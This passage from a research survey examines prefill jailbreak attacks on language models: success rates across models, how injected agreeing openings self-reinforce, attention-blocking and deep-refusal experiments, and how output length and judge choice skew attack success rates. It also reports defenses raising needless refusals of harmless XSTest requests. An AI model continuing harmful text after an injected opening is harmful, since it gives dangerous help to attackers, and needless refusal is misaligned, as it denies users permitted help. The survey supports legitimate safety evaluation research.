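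Newer models vary much more in how they respond to an opening. Many no longer comply after a few agreeing words, though most of these remain vulnerable to more effective openings. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 models with 23 kinds of opening in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, allowing five attempts per request with each kind. On six recent models, a generic agreeing phrase succeeded for only 19.6% of requests on average, a phrase that named the topic of the request for 47.1%, and the most effective kind of opening for 73.7%. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026) reports success rates of up to 99% on some frontier models, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly immune.

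### How the opening can act through later text

An injected opening can keep its effect even as it becomes a smaller share of the text, because it can influence what the model writes next. If the opening leads to one harmful sentence, that sentence is further evidence that the text is a harmful answer. The most likely continuation is then more harmful text, which adds to that evidence.

In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) developed a theory that makes this argument more precise. They treat a model's possible outputs as a mixture of kinds, such as harmful and safe answers. A critical window is a short stretch of generation in which the output settles into one kind. To locate it, an experimenter can delete the end of a finished answer and have the model rewrite it repeatedly. If the new versions are nearly always of the same kind as the original, the text that was kept had already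 determined the kind.

In a mixture of two kinds, each token changes the odds that the answer is harmful:

new odds = old odds × p_H(xᵢ) / p_S(xᵢ),

where p_H(xᵢ) and p_S(xᵢ) are the probabilities of token xᵢ in harmful and safe answers, given the text before it. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to a request would be harmful, and an attacker injects three tokens that are each ten times as likely in harmful answers. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. If the model then writes five tokens that are each twice as likely in harmful answers, the probability reaches 99.7%.

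Some continuations will instead favour the safe kind. With an exact mixture, these cases balance out, so the average probability of the harmful kind stays at 91% however long the answer becomes, although individual answers become more clearly harmful or more clearly safe. The effect of the three injected tokens is therefore not diluted in this model, even as they become a negligible part of the text.

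Li, Karan and Chen prove a related result. Suppose an experimenter keeps enough of each harmful answer that the total variation distance between harmful and safe beginnings is at least 1 − ε². The distribution of the rewritten answers then differs from that of the original harmful ones by at most

ε · (1 + max(1, W) / √2),

where W is the ratio of safe to harmful answers in the mixture. If harmful answers make up 1% of the total, W is 99, and ε = 0.001 gives a maximum difference of 7.1%. The number of tokens still to be written does not appear in the bound.

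In their theoretical example of jailbreaks, Li, Karan and Chen assume that safe answers always open with some form of refusal. Under this assumption, the critical window falls in the first few tokens, and its width does not depend on the length of the answer. Recovery training works in this example by making some harmful openings lead to refusals, so that such an opening no longer settles the outcome. Their experiments on critical windows used maths and reasoning problems, where the windows often coincided with mistakes. Language models can also agree, give some harmful detail and then decline, but the example leaves this out because it treats answers as a mixture of two fixed kinds.

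Developers can also use the decisive early tokens for defense. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to start each reply by assessing the user's intent and stating whether they would comply or refuse. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average share of safe replies to attacks spread over several messages rose from 59.9% to 90.4%, but needless refusals on XSTest rose from 10.0% to 20.4%. They did not test injected openings, and an attacker who controls the start of the answer could presumably write the decision as well.

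### Blocking the model's view of the opening

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested more directly whether a model keeps relying on the opening. Kwon injected a short agreeing phrase into Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small instruction-tuned model, and blocked attention from the newly written tokens to that phrase. The test used 100 harmful requests and a stretch of 18 new tokens:

| When attention to the opening was blocked | Refusals | Harmful content |
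|---|---|---|
| Never | 3% | 51% |
| First half of the new tokens | 24% | 18% |
| Second half | 4% | 53% |
| Throughout | 29% | 3% |

Blocking an equal amount of attention to other parts of the input during the first half of the answer left refusals at 1% and harmful content at 50%, so the effect was specific to the opening. By the second half, the model could continue a harmful answer without attending to the opening. This fits the self-reinforcement argument, and it means that a later fall in attention to the opening need not weaken the attack.

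The later attention still contributed to the harmful content, however. Blocking attention to the opening throughout the answer removed most of the harmful content that remained when it was blocked only in the first half. The model may rely on the opening when its own early text has not set a clear direction. A stretch of 18 tokens is also weak evidence about an answer of several hundred.

The same intervention worked in the base model, which has no safety training to override. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% when Kwon blocked an equal amount of attention elsewhere. The opening's effect therefore seems to come mostly from the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text consistently. Safety training mainly affected what the model did once the opening lost its effect. The instruction-tuned version sometimes refused, while the base model's text degraded.

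The effect also depends on which task the opening agrees to. When Kwon kept the harmful requests but injected an opening that agreed to a harmless task, the model almost never refused, yet none of its answers contained harmful instructions. A tester who only searches for refusal phrases would wrongly count these answers as successful attacks.

### Signs of harm grow clearer as the answer grows

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that a harmful answer can become easier to interrupt as it gets longer, if someone intervenes, although self-reinforcement might suggest the opposite. Chat software marks the start of each of the model's turns with special tokens called the assistant header. The researchers inserted these tokens partway through harmful and harmless answers and examined the model's internal state there. For comparison, they also examined its state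 at the last token of the answer itself.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped before the answer began. As the answer grew, they separated at the inserted header but overlapped more at the last written token. A linear classifier using the header states distinguished harmful from harmless answers with over 99.5% accuracy across several model families. Classifiers using the last written token did substantially worse.

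More harmful text thus gives the model more information about harm, but that information is harder to read at the position where the model normally continues the text. This may be why self-reinforcement and improving detection can occur together. A successful classifier shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to choose the next word.

To see how often models refuse deep into an answer, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues first trained a model to write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They injected the beginnings of these answers into other models, then searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases:

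| Model | Requests | Tokens injected | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical models, including gpt-oss | AdvBench | 25 | Below 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | AdvBench | 100 | Below 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Four collections | 500 | 0% to 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B after recovery training | Four collections | 500 | 47% to 61% |

Recovery training of the kind Qi and colleagues proposed helped, but less at greater depths. Across the models that had it, the refusal rate fell to about 40% at a depth of 500 tokens. The original training recipe used 100 harmful tokens. Inserting the assistant header brought Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate back above 95%, even after 500 tokens. Stopping the answer whenever the classifier detected harm worked almost every time at depths of up to 2,500 tokens.

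Yang and colleagues measured a related change in other models. As they injected more text, an internal signal associated with refusal fell to the level seen with harmless requests. A signal associated with harmfulness also weakened, but stayed above the level for harmless requests. *Any-Depth Alignment* found a stronger separation, but the results are compatible because it measured at a newly inserted header, while Yang and colleagues tracked the signals through the answer's own tokens.

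Their attack results are consistent with this. In three models, success rates were 54% to 89% with a short opening and 83% to 94% with 500 injected tokens. The long openings contained parts of actual harmful answers, so they differed from the short ones in content as well as length. In both conditions, the model could write up to 512 new tokens.

The inserted header can also make models refuse harmless requests. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues reported few needless refusals, but when Yang and colleagues ran the method, refusals of the harmless XSTest requests rose from 7.6% to 40.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.0% to 48.0% in Qwen3.5 4B. Part of the header's effect may therefore be to make models more likely to refuse any request, since they have learned to refuse at the start of a new turn.

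### Refusals that return later

A 50-token search can miss a refusal that comes later. When Struppek and colleagues injected text into models that write out their reasoning before answering, the harmful content typically appeared in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. They counted these cases as successes because the reasoning already contained detailed harmful information. A judge that saw only the final answer would have counted many of them as failures.

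*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) tested requests that break off partway and found a similar pattern within ordinary answers. Harmful content tended to come before the end of a sentence and refusals after it. When an instruction discouraged the model from ending the sentence, the refusal came later. When LLaDA went back to refusing, the refusal also sometimes came after a completed sentence of agreement.

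Models may be more likely to change course at the end of a sentence, at the end of the reasoning and after a new assistant header, because a new piece of text begins at each of these places and the preceding words constrain the next ones less. Nobody has tested whether this explains all three cases. If it does, a longer answer gives the model more places to return to refusing, which would work against self-reinforcement. Such refusals would limit further harm but would not remove what the model had already written.

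### Answers that stop early

Raising the token limit does not change an answer that ends before reaching it. In *From Threat to Tool*, Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) injected a phrase into Llama 3.1 8B's answers to JailbreakBench requests and recorded when the model stopped writing. The limit was 300 tokens, but many answers ended between steps 10 and 30. As with LLaDA's short answers, stopping early can limit the harm even when the model does not refuse.

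With an ordinary injected opening, the answers averaged 154.5 tokens. If the same 300-token limit applied, at most 51.5% of them (154.5/300) could have reached it.

When a tester raises an autoregressive model's output limit and keeps the same random draws, only answers that reached the old limit can change. If the judge is consistent, the success rate can therefore change by no more than the share of answers that reached that limit. If 10% of answers reached a 300-token limit, raising it to 1,024 could change the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. This bound does not hold for a diffusion model, where a longer row can change every answer from its first token.

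Not all models stop early. In Struppek and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS's harmful answers averaged 1,754 tokens with general-purpose openings. With an opening designed for that model, they averaged 2,912 tokens, and many stopped only because they reached the 4,096-token limit. These averages include only successful attacks, in which both judges rated the answer as strongly helpful for a harmful purpose. They show that long autoregressive answers can remain usable, but not how many answers started out harmful and then refused, stopped or broke down.

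### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies varies the length of the model's own text while keeping the injected opening fixed:

| Study | Injected text | New text allowed or examined |
|---|---|---|
| Kwon | A short phrase | 18 tokens |
| Zhang, Estornell and colleagues | Up to 2,500 tokens | 50 tokens |
| Chae and colleagues | A short phrase | Up to 300 tokens |
| Yang and colleagues | A short phrase or 500 tokens | Up to 512 tokens |
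| Struppek and colleagues | 23 kinds of opening | Up to 4,096 tokens |

Comparing the success rates in the last column would not show how answer length changes the effect of an injected opening, because the models, requests, openings and judges all differ. Struppek and colleagues call for a systematic study of the opening's length and structure, but such a study would not test the effect of answer length.

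The experiment would need less compute than its diffusion equivalent. Since a longer answer contains the shorter ones, a tester could generate each answer once with a high token limit and then cut it at 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens. The judge should also rate each new stretch separately, with the earlier text available for context. Otherwise, harmful instructions near the start could keep the whole answer's rating high after the model had stopped adding to them.

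Harmfulness could fade in the later stretches either because the opening had lost its influence or because the model had finished the task. To check, the tester could let the model write, for example, 200 tokens, then have it continue both with the opening still in its context and with the opening removed. If the two continuations were equally harmful, the model's own text would be enough to sustain the attack. If the continuation with the opening was more harmful, the gap between the two at 200, 500 and 1,000 tokens would measure how quickly the opening's direct influence fades.

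## What a success rate at one length can and cannot show

Benchmark designers noticed in 2024 that a jailbreak's success rate depends on how much text the model writes. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, made length part of their definition of the attack success rate:

ASR = (1/N) Σᵢ c(f_T(xᵢ), y),

where f_T(xᵢ) is the model's T-token output for the i-th attack prompt, y is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, and c is 1 if the judge finds that behaviour in the output and 0 if not. Many judges at the time only searched the output for refusal phrases. With such judges, changing T moved the success rate by up to 30%. Earlier papers had not agreed on a value, so Mazeika and colleagues considered comparisons between them close to meaningless. They fixed T at 512.

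When an autoregressive model always picks its most likely token, its longer answer begins with its shorter one. Extra text can add a refusal phrase but cannot remove one, so a success rate measured by searching for these phrases can only stay level or fall as T grows. Under an ideal judge of harmful content, the rate can only stay level or rise, because extra text can add harmful detail but cannot delete it. The same answers could therefore produce a falling or a rising curve, depending on the judge.

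*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) set a much lower default limit of 150 tokens. That may be enough to see whether a model has started to comply, but it would cover less than a tenth of the average harmful answer from GPT-OSS in Struppek and colleagues' tests. The benchmark also barred attackers from inserting text into the model's answer, so the limit was not chosen with injected context in mind.

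Mazeika and colleagues chose a 512-token limit so that the result from their own, more robust classifier could converge. This makes sense for autoregressive models, since raising the limit changes little once most answers have ended. A masked diffusion model may not converge. When Mo and colleagues tested one such model, LLaDA, with injected text, its harmful rates fell by 24 to 43 points as the output length rose from 512 to 1,024 positions.

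In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) still found no consistent standard for response length. Some researchers fixed the number of tokens the judge reads, and others fixed the number the model writes. Beyer and colleagues recommend judging the whole response up to its end-of-text token because this is closest to ordinary use. With LLaDA, however, the tester must still choose a length, because the end-of-text token can move when the tester gives the model more positions to fill. A broken answer may also never reach an end-of-text token.

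### The same model under different defaults

Studies of the same diffusion models have not settled on a common length either:

| Source of the settings | Answer tokens | Denoising steps | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 512 | None (autoregressive) | 1 |
| JailbreakBench | 150 | None (autoregressive) | 1 |
| He and colleagues | 128 | 32 | 4 |
| Mo and colleagues | 256 | 256 | 1 |
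| Zhang and colleagues, fixed-place tests | 256 | 128 | 2 |

Matching the output length alone would not make these studies comparable. He et al. gave LLaDA the 100 plain JailbreakBench requests at 128 tokens, and GPT-4o judged 15% of the answers harmful. Mo et al. used the same model, requests, output length and judge model, and found 0%. The Wilson intervals are about 9% to 23% and 0% to 4%, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the difference. The two studies filled different numbers of tokens per step, and the temperature and the exact instructions to the judge may also have differed. Nobody has isolated the cause, but a 15-point gap at the same nominal length is as large as many of the effects these papers report.

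### Conclusions that change with length

Some of the results described earlier would lead to different conclusions at different lengths. On JailbreakBench, with a prefix and long suffix, the harmful rate was 9 points higher for left-to-right decoding than for random order at 256 positions, but 24 points lower at 512 and 45 points lower at 1,024. A tester who used only 256 positions might have concluded that left-to-right decoding was more dangerous.

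The difference between short and long suffixes also changes with output length. At 256 positions, LLaDA's harmful rate was 12 to 17 points higher with the short suffix than with the long one, but at 512 it was at most 3 points higher. The evidence that longer injected text can be weaker in LLaDA therefore comes mostly from the shorter answers.

A difference between models at one output length can also disappear at another. In Zhang and colleagues' fixed-place tests, MMaDA-Base was 20 points more vulnerable than LLaDA-Instruct at 128 tokens. At 1,024 tokens it was 4 points less vulnerable, a difference well within sampling error.

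A single short test can also miss a failure. LLaDA without injected text looked completely safe at 128 positions, but at 1,024 it gave harmful answers to 13% or 14% of requests. Yang and Pan's 128-token trial runs likewise missed the repetition that dominated longer texts.

### The case for fixing the length anyway

Readers can compare a new attack with an old one without rerunning both if the success rates were measured at the same output length, even an arbitrary one, and the other settings match too. If one paper reports a success rate at 128 tokens and the next reports one at 512, a reader cannot tell whether the attack improved.

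The computation required is another reason. At one token per step, a 1,024-position answer takes four times as many steps as a 256-position answer, and each step processes about four times as many positions, so the longer answer takes roughly 16 times the computation. This estimate ignores the request and the extra computation for attention over long sequences. Testing 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 positions would take about 21 times as much computation as testing 256 alone.

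The extra computation matters less for attacks that already need a long search. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 forward passes for a single request under GCG's default settings, while generating one answer at each of the four lengths would add 1,920. But most of the attacks discussed here insert ready-made text without a search, so generating answers takes up most of their computation.

For autoregressive models, cutting one long answer at several lengths takes less computation and is more reliable than generating a separate answer for each limit, because differences between separate runs could easily look like effects of length. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a software toolbox for jailbreak tests, reports that a common method of generating answers in batches reproduced Llama 3.1 8B's 256-token reference answers only 19% of the time, even though the model always picked its most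 likely token. A corrected method reproduced 71%.

A fixed length also gives researchers less opportunity to choose a flattering result. Suppose an attack's true success rate is 50% at all four lengths, and a researcher tests 50 requests at each. If the sampling errors are independent, the highest of the four observed rates will average about 57%. Using the same requests at every length would probably reduce this inflation but not remove it. Researchers can keep most of the benefit of a fixed length by declaring one main length before the test and reporting the others alongside it.

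### How judges treat hedged and cut-off answers

Even at a fixed length, the success rate depends on how the judge handles imperfect answers. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with human labels on 300 answers. Three experts labelled the 200 answers that came from jailbreak attempts, and the other 100 were harmless examples from XSTest. A rule-based judge agreed with the human labels 56.0% of the time, HarmBench's classifier 78.3%, and Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 more than 90%. HarmBench's classifier also wrongly flagged 26.8% of the harmless answers, many of them from XSTest.

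The choice of judge can also reverse the ranking of attacks on diffusion models. When He and colleagues searched LLaDA's JailbreakBench answers for refusal phrases, ReNeLLM appeared to beat their own formatting attack by 97% to 92%. With GPT-4o as the judge, the formatting attack won by 86% to 63%. On HarmBench, ReNeLLM's success rate against Dream was 84% by the phrase search but only 6% by the benchmark's classifier.

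Cutting an answer short can make the measured success rate too high, because a phrase search can miss a refusal that would have come after the cut. It can also make the rate too low, because a judge of content can miss harmful details that would have come later. A diffusion model given a short output length may instead write a complete answer that is too vague to count as harmful.

Mazeika and colleagues proposed testing judges on three kinds of awkward output: answers that refuse and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to a different request. Many earlier judges did badly on these tests. The tests don't cover cut-off or degenerate answers, which need to be tested separately.

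### Scoring usefulness instead of the absence of refusal

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* introduced a judge that measures how useful an answer would be to someone with a harmful aim. It found that other scoring methods greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, compared with human judgements. One reason was that jailbreaks tended to make models less capable, so a model could stop refusing and still give poor help.

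The judge decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, from 1 to 5. The score is

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is specificity and c is convincingness. A refusal scores 0, and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1.

Under the scoring instructions, a disclaimer does not lower the score outside creative writing, so a hedged answer can still count as fully harmful. The judge rates only text relevant to the request, so a long answer with usable instructions followed by repetition should keep most of its score. If nothing in the answer is relevant or specific enough to help, the judge records a refusal.

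The last rule works well for measuring harm but poorly for explaining why harm fell, because it gives 0 to an apology, a general discussion of the topic and a page of repeated words alike. A lower average score at 1,024 tokens would show that the answers had become less useful to an attacker, but not whether safety training was responsible.

Turning the score into a success rate can also exaggerate a gradual decline. Suppose an answer must score above 0.5 to count as a success. An answer with a specificity of 4 and a convincingness of 4 scores 0.75 and passes. If clumsier writing lowers its convincingness to 2, it scores 0.5 and fails, even though it is just as specific. Reporting the average score next to the success rate would show how much the scores fell.

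Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the criteria for success matter even without an attack. They gave Llama 2 7B each of 50 unchanged harmful requests 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, and counted a request as a success if at least one answer passed the check being used. The success rate was 100% with a search for refusal phrases, 80% with a fine-tuned classifier and 50% when Qwen3 30B applied the StrongREJECT criteria. An informal manual check put it at about 42%. With one attempt per request, all three automatic methods gave 0%.

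Some of the answers that passed the phrase search were incoherent text containing words from the request. Longer answers from diffusion models can contain the same kind of text, so worsening prose could look like a rise in harm under a phrase search. In another test, attackers translated the requests into languages with little training data. The success rate was 96.0% by phrase search but 2.7% by the StrongREJECT criteria. Of the 50 final answers reviewed from one model, 31 had only translated the request back into English.

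### Two judges, opposite verdicts on broken text

More sophisticated judges can also misclassify degenerate text. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) altered the internal state of autoregressive models to suppress refusals. In Gemma 2 9B, one version of the intervention made half of the 240 answers collapse into repetition. HarmBench's classifier rated 1.7% of the collapsed answers as harmful, while Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier, rated 98.3% of them as harmful. The two classifiers largely agreed on the fluent answers.

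This disagreement created a false result. Under Llama Guard, the intervention that caused the collapse had a success rate of 64.8% and a gentler version had 18.4%, an apparent difference of 46 points. When Dang and Ngo counted degenerate answers as failures, the rates were 15.8% and 17.3%.

A length test could go wrong in the same way. Suppose half of the fluent answers are harmful at every length, and that no answers are degenerate at 256 tokens but 60% are at 1,024. For the same answers, the measured rate falls from 50% to 21% if the judge treats degenerate text as HarmBench's classifier did, and rises to 79% if it treats such text as Llama Guard did.

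Dang and Ngo counted an answer as degenerate if it was at least 200 bytes long and zlib, a standard compression program, reduced it to less than a fifth of its original size. Repetitive text compresses well because the program can store one copy and refer back to it. The rule takes little compute, needs no judge and would catch an answer that repeats one sentence until the end.

The compression rule would need adjusting for a comparison of lengths, because even fluent text tends to compress better as it gets longer. The rule can also discard harmful answers. If ordinary text compresses to half its size and repetition to almost nothing, an answer that is readable for its first 35% and repetitive after that would compress to about 17.5% of its size and count as degenerate. In a 1,024-token answer, the readable part could contain about 360 tokens of instructions. The rule would also miss the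 incoherence that random decoding order may produce, because a string of unrelated words does not compress well. Compression works best as a measure of repetition, used alongside a separate judgement of harm.

Human checks can show whether the judge itself is changing with length. If α is the true share of harmful answers, Nguyen and colleagues write the share that the judge reports as

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

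where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose α is 50% at two lengths and the FPR is 5% at both. If the judge catches 95% of harmful answers at 256 tokens but only 75% at 1,024, because broken endings put it off, the reported rate falls from 50% to 40%. The answers have not become any less harmful.

Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. They compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found disagreements of up to 25% for particular attacks. For a length test, the hand-checked sample should include answers of every length tested, since a judge that works on 128-token answers may not work on 1,024-token ones.

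### Reporting success over many settings

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should report success over the whole range of settings they tested. They propose two measures to accompany the best success rate. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

It is 0 if every setting works equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many settings works. Union Coverage is the share of requests for which at least one setting succeeds:

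UC = |⋃ᵥ S(v)| / |P|,

where S(v) is the set of requests that succeed under setting v and P is the set of all requests.

They tested PAIR with nine combinations of template and number of rounds, and an attack based on a cipher with 36 combinations of settings. Each test used 100 HarmBench requests:

| Attack and model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | UC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
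| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Cipher, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Cipher, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

The best setting of the cipher attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 17 requests, but 43 were vulnerable to at least one setting. Maple and colleagues argue that the best setting's success rate understates the risk, because an attacker can try several settings and different settings succeed on different requests.

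They did not vary output length, but their definitions apply to it directly. These are the values for LLaDA on AdvBench, calculated from the rates that Mo and colleagues measured at the four lengths:

| Injected context | Best rate (length) | Mean rate | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% (1,024) | 6.0% | 0.54 |
| Safe suffix | 58% (512) | 30.8% | 0.47 |
| Short suffix | 78% (512) | 60.8% | 0.22 |
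| Long suffix | 75% (512) | 50.3% | 0.33 |
| Prefix and short suffix | 90% (256) | 70.0% | 0.22 |
| Prefix and long suffix | 87% (256) | 68.5% | 0.21 |

Relative to its best rate, the model was most sensitive to length when it received no injected text. A single short test also gives the most misleading reassurance in this condition. But the VSM does not reflect the order of the lengths. It is 0.22 for the short suffix both with and without a prefix, although the rates peak at different lengths. It also depends on which lengths the tester includes. Without the 1,024-position result, the short suffix's VSM falls from 0.22 to 0.11. Reports of the VSM should therefore always include the full set of rates.

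Sampling error inflates the VSM too, because the highest observed rate is partly due to chance. In the earlier example, where the true rate was 50% at every length, an observed best of 57% and a mean of 50% would give a VSM of about 0.13 even though length had no effect.

Union Coverage requires the outcome of each request at each length, which Mo and colleagues do not report, but their averages set limits on it. Without injected text, between 13% (the highest single rate) and 24% (the sum of the four rates) of AdvBench requests produced a harmful answer at one or more lengths. These limits apply to the average over the six decoding orders. With most of the injected contexts, the upper limit is 100%, so the published figures are little help in estimating the union.

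Union Coverage over lengths adds almost nothing for an autoregressive model, because an ideal judge of harmful content would find every success in the longest answers. It matters more for a diffusion model, since an attacker can try several lengths for each request, as Mo and colleagues did with their automated search.

Union Coverage also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge has a 5% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, a request that never produced a harmful answer would still have an 18.5% chance of counting as a success at one or more of four lengths. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the unmodified request the same number of attempts as the attack. For a length test, this means running the unmodified requests at every length and reporting their Union Coverage too.

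### A worked reporting table

A report on length should assign each answer exactly one outcome. An answer counts as usable harm if any part of it would help with the harmful request. Of the remaining answers, those that decline in readable text are refusals, and those that are mostly repetition or meaningless text are degenerate. The rest have drifted into harmless discussion. Very short or empty answers need a separate check, because they could be refusals or padding failures.

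JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, and these harmless requests could serve as a control for writing quality.

The figures below are invented. They describe one model, one injected text of constant size and 200 harmful requests, with the block size, temperature and judge held constant:

| | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising steps | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
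| Tokens per step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median effective length | 122 | 238 | 455 | 1,006 |
| **Usable harm** | 50% | 64% | 60% | 35% |
| **Refusal** | 22% | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| **Harmless drift** | 26% | 20% | 17% | 14% |
| **Degeneration without usable harm** | 2% | 4% | 14% | 43% |
| Usable harm followed by degeneration | 0% | 2% | 11% | 24% |
| Usable harm with nothing injected | 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
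| Degeneration on harmless requests | 2% | 5% | 24% | 65% |

The four rows in bold add up to 100% at each length. The row below them counts answers already included under usable harm.

A paper that tested only 256 positions would report a success rate of 64%, and one that tested only 1,024 would report 35%. The full table shows that refusals became slightly less common at the longer length, so they did not cause the difference. Degeneration without usable harm rose by 39 points. In total, 67% of the 1,024-position answers broke down, close to the 65% for harmless requests, so the model probably has a general problem with writing long answers. A compression filter could remove from the success rate the 24% of answers that gave usable harm before breaking down.

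The best rate is 64% and the mean is 52.3%, which gives a VSM of 0.18. Calculating Union Coverage would require the individual outcomes. With 200 requests, the margin of error on the best rate is about 7 percentage points either way, before allowing for the judge's mistakes.

A smaller version of the test could run all 200 requests at 256 positions and a random 50 of them at the other three lengths. By the earlier estimate, this would take about six times as much compute as the 256-position test alone, instead of 21 times. The margin of error at the other lengths would be up to 14 percentage points either way, which is too wide to locate a peak precisely but narrow enough to detect a fall from 64% to 35%.
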